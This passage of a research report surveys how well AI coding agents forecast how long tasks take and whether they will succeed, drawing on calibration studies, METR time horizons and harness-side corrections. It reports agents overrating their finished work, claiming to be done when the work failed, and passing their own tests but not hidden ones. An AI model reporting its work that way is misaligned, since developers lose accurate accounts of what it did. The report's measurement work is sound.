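The last condition removed the model's encrypted reasoning from the transcript as well as the time cues. This may matter most for the science questions, where much of the work is reasoning. Those questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's error. Without them, the typical error was a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. In 29 of its 46 replies, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again.

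Without time cues, an agent can still use the length of its transcript to estimate run time. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with run time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports had slightly lower correlations, at 0.86 and 0.48. Counting events therefore ranked runs by duration about as well as asking the agent.

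When Garikaparthi asked models to recall how long they had taken, without any cues, their answers were often far off. GPT-4o reported an average of 42 seconds for responses that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for work that took ten minutes.

Not having a clock helps explain why agents don't correct their forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts are too long. A model without a clock could just as easily guess too low, as the small open models did.

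### Unknown generation speed

An agent could also forecast its time by estimating how many tokens it will produce and multiplying by the time each one takes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models connect length with time. They showed six models pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time from the text alone, and 93% to 100% when they also saw the token counts. But models could answer correctly by picking the longer response, without knowing their own speed, which they would need to convert length into seconds.

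Some information about length exists inside a model before it starts writing. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear formula to predict the length of a response from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. On school maths problems, the predictions for one Llama model missed by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. The improvement is modest, and the study covered single responses from small models. An agent's run consists of many responses, and their number depends on test results and error messages that don't exist yet. The study also doesn't show that a model can report this information when asked.

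Agents predict their token use poorly. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect each coding task and estimate how many tokens they would need. All eight tended to underestimate, and the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39. An agent that underestimates its tokens but overestimates its time may be assuming that it writes more slowly than it does. For example, if it predicts half the tokens it really needs and 1.5 times the minutes, its forecast implies a third of its actual speed.

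This comparison is only suggestive. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, and the underestimates in Bai and colleagues' study were largest for tokens the agent reads, which take much less time than tokens it writes. Neither study shows that agents estimate their time from tokens. A better test would be to tell the agent its speed in tokens per second, or run the same model on much faster hardware, and see whether the forecasts improve. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list both as future work.

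Garikaparthi did vary how much reasoning a model does, which also changes how long it takes. GPT-5 overestimated by a median of 7.8 times at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times at the highest, probably because the model took longer and the actual time came closer to its forecasts. Qwen3-8B underestimated. Turning on its thinking mode made it produce three to five times as many tokens, but its forecasts didn't allow for the extra work, so the median fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the actual time.

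Garikaparthi also told GPT-5 how far off one of its forecasts had been. Its average overestimate then fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The drop could mean that GPT-5 had lacked information about its own speed, but the second figure came from different tasks, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement.

The harness affects run time too. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, but Sol and Fable 5 made similar forecasts in both. A forecast that is right in one harness could therefore be wrong in the other.

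Even within one harness, the provider can change how fast an agent runs. In the ProgramBench test, the agents spent more than 80% of their time generating text rather than waiting for tools. If a provider doubled the generation speed, such a run would take at most 60% as long, and every forecast would become too long by a further factor of about 1.7 unless the agent adjusted. Some providers already sell the same model at several speeds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested only three agents from two companies, through a mixture of subscriptions and paid interfaces, so the biases they measured may not hold for another model, or for the same model on a faster service.

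## How well do AI agents predict whether they will succeed?

Agents are mostly too optimistic about whether they will succeed, even though they are mostly too pessimistic about how long a task will take. They tend to overestimate their chance of success most on work where they usually fail. Their estimates are still of some use, because they tend to give somewhat higher odds to tasks they go on to complete than to tasks they fail.

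### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changing 107 lines of code across four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance that the first agent's work would pass the task's tests.

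The estimating agent could read the code but never saw test results. Before the work, it had only the task description and the original code. During the work, it read the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets (0.50 is no better than chance).

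| When the agent made the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
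| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Before starting work, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely separate easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. An agent that always answered 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. All three models scored worse than that both before and after the work, even when they looked for bugs.

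Getting another estimate from a different company's model wouldn't have helped much. The three models' estimates before the work were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but their shared prediction was correct for only 13% of those tasks.

The estimates made during the work fell as the runs went on. The average of calibrated estimates would stay the same at every stage of the same set of runs, because it would always match the success rate. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate, then rose to 61% in the reviews of its finished patches.

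This growing doubt did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, as average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). A rule that stopped a run whenever the estimate dropped would have stopped good runs about as readily as bad ones. Gemini did somewhat better, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

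### Why a finished patch may mislead

In this experiment, all three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when they reviewed a finished patch than when they had read only the task, even though the patch gave them more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention to how reasonable the code looks and away from how hard the task is.

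One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution needed the exact name of an internal setting, which was hard to find without outside documentation. The finished patch included a name for that setting and sensible-looking logic around it. The reviewing agent gave the patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed.

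The evidence that seeing the patch makes judgement worse is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the three models showed a statistically significant difference. All three had a lower AUROC after the work, but if seeing the patch had no effect, that would happen by chance about one time in eight.

If plausible patches are the problem, looking for bugs should lower the estimates for failed patches more than for successful ones. With Gemini, the estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and with Opus 4.5 they fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was significant. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 12 and 11 points, so looking for bugs lowered the estimates about equally for both. The statistical correction mentioned earlier lowers estimates overall more accurately, without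 another review.

The search can find real faults. An ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for Open Library, an online book catalogue, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would leave the new information out of the output and gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. But in the engineer's case, the search found only minor concerns and the estimate was still 85%. The search also cost more, at $0.52 a patch against $0.23 for an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work gave a calibration error of 0.32, almost as good as the search's 0.30.

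An agent's own tests can also give false reassurance. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, agents finished 74% of the stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the previous stage had failed, the pass rate was 24.5%.

A different explanation is that models favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong answers a near-zero probability of being correct when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it.

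Neither effect explains much of what Kaddour and colleagues found, because their reviewer was a fresh agent with no earlier commitment to the patch. They also had two of the models review each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, so they weren't simply favouring their own work. GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 91% for GPT's and 72% for its own. GPT's patches did succeed more often across the full set of tasks, but both models overestimated the success rate of both sets of patches.

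Judging finished work may be easier in other settings. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) asked four models for their confidence after they finished tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps. The AUROC averaged 0.72, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews of SWE-bench Pro patches.

### When a wrong guess costs money

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the experiments penalized the models for failing.

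In the first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt, and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off the reasoning that some models do before answering, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed.

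In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine job offers in a row. Each offer was a Python task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its estimated chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result before the next offer. All the models could solve half the tasks, and none could solve the other half. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every offer. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

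Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profit had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer than at the first, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. No model fully corrected its estimates, and even at the ninth offer, every model's average stated chance of success was above 50%.

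The models' choices were roughly rational, given these inflated estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for an estimated chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They let this cut-off vary with the money the model had earned so far. The cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions. The models were also averse to risk, so they declined some contracts that they thought were more likely than not to succeed.

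Suppose a contract earns $1 on success and loses $1 on failure, and its true chance of success is 40%. Accepting it loses 20 cents on average (0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20). If a model estimates the chance at 70%, accepting appears to gain 40 cents on average, so the model accepts. That decision is reasonable given the estimate, and the loss comes from the estimate being 30 points too high. If agents generally behave this way, correcting their estimates should improve their choices without separate training in how to decide.

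This was a fairly easy test of rationality. The model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the estimate. The tasks were also unusually clear-cut, because Barkan and colleagues left out those that some models could solve and others couldn't.

The third experiment was closer to how developers use agents. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to fix 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per bug. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug. According to the prompt, the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than success on the task.

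Most of the models' estimates didn't improve as they worked on each bug, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on bugs they would go on to fix, which at first improved their discrimination between successes and failures. Their confidence then rose more slowly on bugs they would fail to fix, and the early improvement disappeared. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call.

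The Sonnet models' confidence rose during the work, while Opus 4.5's fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent, which read the record with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on who gives the estimate and what the prompt draws attention to. The studies also differ on finished work, since several Sonnet models were much better at telling their successes from their failures when asked to reflect on the answer they had just submitted.

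### Do more capable models give better estimates?

Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. On the short Python tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they would solve, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In the contract experiment, Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the bug fixes, models that reasoned before answering predicted success no better than models that didn't. GPT-4o was the only model that became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest of the ten. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also found that size alone didn't help. After one standard kind of training, Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all stated confidence close to 100%.

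A comparison of 2026 models seems at first to show that more capable models predict their success better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models worked at a command line on two sets of tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Before each task, the model read the description and estimated its chance of success five times. Suvarna and colleagues averaged these estimates and measured actual success over up to 32 attempts per task, so luck on a single run affects these results less than in most of the other studies. Each average estimate below is the actual success rate plus the reported gap.

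| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: average estimate | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: actual success | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: gap (points) | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: average estimate | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual success | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: gap (points) | 15 | 24 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident on both sets, but it looks better calibrated largely because it solves more of the tasks. On TBLite, the three models' estimates differed by at most nine percentage points, while their success rates differed by as much as 31. Similarly, Opus 4.8's time forecasts looked accurate because its runs were long. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

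GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21. It would have scored slightly better, about 0.20, if it had given its 73% success rate as the estimate for every task. But all three models lowered their estimates on the harder set by nearly as much as their success rates fell.

Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the one clear case of underconfidence. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own finished work on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding tasks also used for the time forecasts. These scores estimate how good the work is, not the probability that it passes. Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from earlier in 2026, overrated their work by about 20 points on average and often gave themselves around 80 even when the result was much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026,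 also overrated its work, with scores in the mid-90s for several runs that passed less than half of the hidden tests.

Opus 5 may be more modest than the other models, but its higher scores could also explain the difference. It scored 96.8% on these tasks and Sol scored 82.0%, so if both tended to answer in the mid-80s, Opus 5 would look underconfident and Sol slightly overconfident. On the hardest task, rebuilding the PHP programming language, both models estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. The wording of the question may also have affected the estimates. The older models had to print a score "from your own sense of effort" before they stopped, while Opus 5 and Sol were asked afterwards how well they had done. The experiment didn't test either pair of models with the other pair's question.

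Other results for models from mid-2026 are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had agents answer questions and state their confidence. Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and got about 82% right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a much larger gap in research mathematics. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to estimate its chance for each. They removed 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%), even with almost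 three weeks and several copies working in parallel.

The model solved nine open conjectures, and its estimates helped predict which ones. It solved three of the nine problems it rated at 80% or more, and three of the 61 it rated below 70%. The AUROC was 0.71, though with so few successes a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and treated that as nearly a full proof, which resembles the reviewer's mistake with plausible patches.

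Greater capability may not bring better estimates partly because models seem to have little special knowledge of themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their past results to predict their own behaviour on a range of tests, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the other models' behaviour from the same records. The experiment tested predictions of behaviour in general rather than success at tasks, but it suggests that an agent's record may be more useful than its opinion of itself. The agents in most of these studies had no such record, and nobody had trained them specifically to predict their own success, which Hathidara has tried to do.

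The mathematics experiment also exaggerates the usual gap, because the model chose its own problems. Even if its estimates had been right on average across all of geometric analysis, the problems it rated above 50% would have included many whose chances it had overestimated, just as the painter who gives the lowest of ten quotes has probably underestimated the job. The developer who delegates only tasks with a stated chance above 60% will likewise tend to pick tasks on which the agent has been too optimistic, so more of them will fail than the agent's estimates imply.

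## How can an agent get better numbers to report?

An agent can forecast from its own judgement of a task, as most of the agents in these experiments did, or from statistics that the harness keeps on past runs. The harness starts and stops every run, so it can record run times without the model's input. Its records show how long the agent usually takes and how often its work passes, and the model's judgement can account for signs that a new task is hard.

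### A time limit from past runs

Suppose the harness has logged the agent's last 19 bug fixes for the developer. From shortest to longest, they took 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 31, 35, 40, 47, 58 and 95 minutes. The median, 20 minutes, is an obvious point estimate. The harness can use conformal prediction to find a time that the next run will probably not exceed. This method works for any distribution of run times.

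If nothing distinguishes the next run from the 19 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the runs are ordered from shortest to longest. It will exceed the 18th shortest past time only if it lands in one of the last two places, which has a 10% chance. So the next run has at least a 90% chance of finishing within that time, 58 minutes. In general, with n past runs and a target probability q, the bound is the time of the run whose rank, counting from the shortest, is (n + 1) × q, rounded up. This requires at least 9 past runs for a 90% bound and 99 for a 99% bound.

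The 90% is an average over all the logs the agent might have collected. Some logs happen to contain too many quick runs, which makes the bound too low. For about one in twelve 19-run logs, fewer than 80% of later runs will finish within the bound. The guarantee also averages over tasks, so a spelling correction and a rewrite both get the same 58-minute bound.

The harness can make the bound depend on the task by using the agent's forecasts. It divides each past run time by the forecast for that run, takes the 18th smallest ratio and multiplies the new forecast by it. If that ratio is 1.4, a forecast of 10 minutes gives a bound of 14 minutes, and a forecast of 40 gives 56. If the forecasts are poor, the bound still holds with 90% probability, but it becomes very loose.

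When tasks are similar, the agent's forecasts may do more harm than good. In AgentTime, the agents' errors had a spread of about 1.2 to 1.3 on the log scale, so even after correcting the average bias, a 90% bound would be about five times the forecast. The run times in the developer's example have a spread of only 0.8, so their 90% bound is less than three times the median. Forecasts should help more when the logged tasks include both exam questions and research projects that take hours.

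### When past runs mislead

The bound depends on the runs being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 run times is equally likely. A new model breaks this condition. In AgentTime, the median run took 6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. If the developer changed models and all her run times grew by the same ratio, the 58-minute bound would cover about 76% of runs.

A faster server makes the old time bound too high, so the user might not delegate a task that would now finish in time. If the harness also logs how many tokens the model wrote and how long its tools ran, it can recalculate the old run times at the new speed. It can't do that for a new model, which may take different steps, so it would need nine new runs before it could give another 90% bound.

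Runs that end early are easier to overlook. Suppose the developer cancels every run that reaches 45 minutes. The log would then show the three longest runs as 45 minutes, and the 90% bound would also be 45 minutes, although about 16% of runs would take longer if she let them finish. Deleting the cancelled runs would lower the bound further, to 40 minutes. The harness should instead record them as "longer than 45 minutes". The longest run with a known duration is then the 16th shortest, at 40 minutes, which gives an 80% bound.

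### Giving the agent a clock

A model has no internal clock, so the harness can add start and end times to every tool result and the total elapsed time to every turn. These times help an agent revise its forecast during a run, but they don't exist yet when it makes the first one. For the first forecast, the agent needs durations from earlier runs, including those of slow single steps. For example, the model can't tell from a bug report that the login page's test suite takes six minutes.

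Measured times from past work improved people's predictions. For agents, there is little direct evidence beyond Garikaparthi's test of feedback with GPT-5, which was inconclusive.

### Success rates by task length

The harness can also count successes, but it needs a test result or the developer's verdict for each run, because agents usually report that they've finished even when the work has failed. A short log gives only a rough success rate. If 14 of 20 fixes worked, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

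Published results can supply a starting point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relates success to the length of a task, meaning the time a skilled person needs for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits this curve to each agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human working time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. The slope β averaged roughly 0.6 in METR's original set of tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that slope, each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

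*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives a simpler model, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This would happen if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any of them ruined the whole task. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, so 50% at one hour becomes 25% at two. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

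In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. The rate fell for every model tested. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the three curves give these chances of success:

| Human working time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (Weibull, k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 0.6) |
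|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task, as Ord had already pointed out. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance on a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks. At two hours, it completes 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall.

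METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The choice between them hardly matters for tasks near the horizon, but it matters a great deal when work must be very reliable, because the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. An agent therefore shouldn't promise a 99% chance of success based on a task's length alone.

All three curves may also be wrong for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent's success rate would fall from 90% to 46% over that range. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve predicted held-out results better under several proper scoring rules.

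### From a time horizon to the developer's bug

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This doesn't mean the agents ran for 27 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, and it doesn't publish their run times because these depend so much on the provider and the setup. A horizon can therefore help an agent forecast whether it will succeed at a task, but not how long the task will take.

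To use the curve, the agent needs the human time for her bug. Her own 45 minutes is probably too low, because she knows the code, while METR's human times mostly come from skilled people who are new to the project. With a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives a 90% chance of success if the human time is two hours, as it might be for a newcomer, and 96% if it is 45 minutes.

The human times behind the horizons are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them are values supplied by experts rather than valid measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. With a slope of 0.6, a 50% forecast would then become 33% or 67%.

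When nobody has timed humans on a task, researchers can estimate the human time from AI models' results. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line explained 81% of the variation on METR's tasks. The method could extend METR's records to untimed benchmarks, but it needs results from several models on each task, so it can't estimate how long it would take to fix a bug that the developer found this morning.

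A larger problem is that METR's tasks are more self-contained than most work and have clearer tests of success. A 27-hour horizon implies a success rate of about 87% on three-hour tasks, but in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. This is one critic's calculation, but even a much smaller gap would make METR's curve too optimistic for work on a company's login page.

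The success rates also go out of date quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. With a slope of 0.6, if today's best model has a 50% chance of completing a task, the best model 3.6 months later would have a 65% chance.

Even an accurate success rate for tasks of a given length is little help in predicting whether a particular task will succeed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for every task would have been roughly calibrated, but for most of them the right forecast was close to 0% or 100%.

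The kind of work can be more informative than its length. In the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If an agent did equal numbers of both and gave those two percentages as its chances of success, its AUROC would be 0.77. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Pro reached 0.53 to 0.64 using their own judgement before starting work. The comparison favours the simple rule, because these two kinds of work differ unusually widely and the SWE-bench Pro tasks were all similar. But a harness that sorts past runs by kind of work could report these success rates without new training.

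### Correcting the stated odds

The harness can also keep the agent's judgement and correct its usual bias. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits a formula to past forecasts and outcomes:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the agent stated and q is the corrected one. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks it gives a 95% chance of success, and on 40% of those it gives an 80% chance. The formula fits both results with a = −1.52 and b = 0.80, and it corrects a new forecast of 90% to 56%.

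As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the tasks in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. That is why it fixed only the calibration when Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. If an agent forecasts 99% for every task and succeeds at 22% of them, the correction can only change every forecast to 22%.

This can still improve the developer's decisions. If she delegates whenever the chance of success is above 60%, accurate forecasts of 22% will stop her from delegating work that usually fails. To find the few tasks worth delegating, she needs new information, such as the kind of work or the results of similar tasks. The harness can combine this information with the agent's judgement by adding terms to the formula. Each added term requires more past outcomes to fit, and a fair test of the formula requires outcomes that weren't used to fit it.

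A correction made for one model can also be wrong for its successor. Opus 4.8 overrated its finished work on ProgramBench but Opus 5 usually underrated its own, so a harness that kept lowering the self-ratings after an upgrade would have made them less accurate.

### Training an agent to forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer and ignores its stated confidence, so a lucky guess at 100% earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues (2025) changed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR, which trains models on single answers with the reward

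Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second part is the Brier score, so the model still does best to state its true chance p of being correct, and its expected reward is then p². A better answer therefore earns more. With the Brier part alone, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0%, an example of how scoring rules can fail when the forecaster controls the outcome.

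Hathidara applied the Brier reward to whole tasks. In the main experiment, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did simulated household chores in ALFWorld, a text-only environment. At each step, it chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The model made six attempts at each task during training. The training scored every forecast against the final result of that attempt, and also rewarded success.

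Across four versions of this training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. In a control that rewarded the model only for succeeding and for writing its forecast in the right format, the error was 0.43. The success rate stayed at about 20%.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because the failed ones ran longer. The untrained model's forecasts of the chance of success averaged 48%, and the trained models' averaged between 8% and 16%. A model that always forecast 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error.

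The first three steps are a harder test, because 20% of those steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating 20% would give a Brier score of 0.16. The untrained model scored 0.23 and the trained models scored between 0.14 and 0.16, so the trained models were at best slightly better than the constant forecast. Training did raise AUROC, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Training mainly taught the model to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained model always gave exactly 50% at the first step. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The trained models were no better at predicting which of several attempts at the same ALFWorld task would succeed. That limitation matters little to a developer deciding whether to delegate a bug, who needs to know which tasks the agent is likely to fail.

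The reward combined a proper scoring rule with other terms. Two versions included a small bonus for forecasts near 50%, to stop the model from stating only 0% or 100%. In the simpler of these, when the true chance is p, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so it should state 18% when the true chance is 5.7%. This may explain why the two versions with this bonus ended with calibration errors of about 0.11, while the two that rewarded varied forecasts ended at about 0.05.

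Hathidara also trained on recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop, using six different rewards for confidence. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a confidence reward, although only three of them were proper scoring rules. The choice of rule can still matter, because AUROC doesn't show whether every forecast is too high.

These models are far smaller than the agents that developers use, and the environments are much simpler than a company's code. A 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC in ALFWorld rose only from 0.70 to 0.73, and the live test in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. It is also unclear how well a trained forecast would carry over to other work. A model that has learned to predict failure in ALFWorld could at first give odds that are too low for bugs it usually fixes, and the harness would then have to raise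 them.

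## Would it be better to give no time estimate at all?

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, not to give time estimates. That rule is defensible, since agents' forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about three. But a user who gets no estimate still has to guess how long to wait, and her guess may be worse than the agent's.

### What deployed agents do

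The instruction was part of Claude Code's system prompt, the text that a harness gives the model before the user's first request. Anthropic doesn't publish this prompt, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, but parts of it are visible while the program runs, and users have posted copies. That article lists the changes in version 2.0, from September 2025, and none of them is a rule about time estimates. The rule appears in *Claude Code System Prompt*, a full copy from 9 December 2025, under the heading "Planning without timelines". The agent had to plan in concrete steps without ever suggesting timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks", and leave scheduling to the user.

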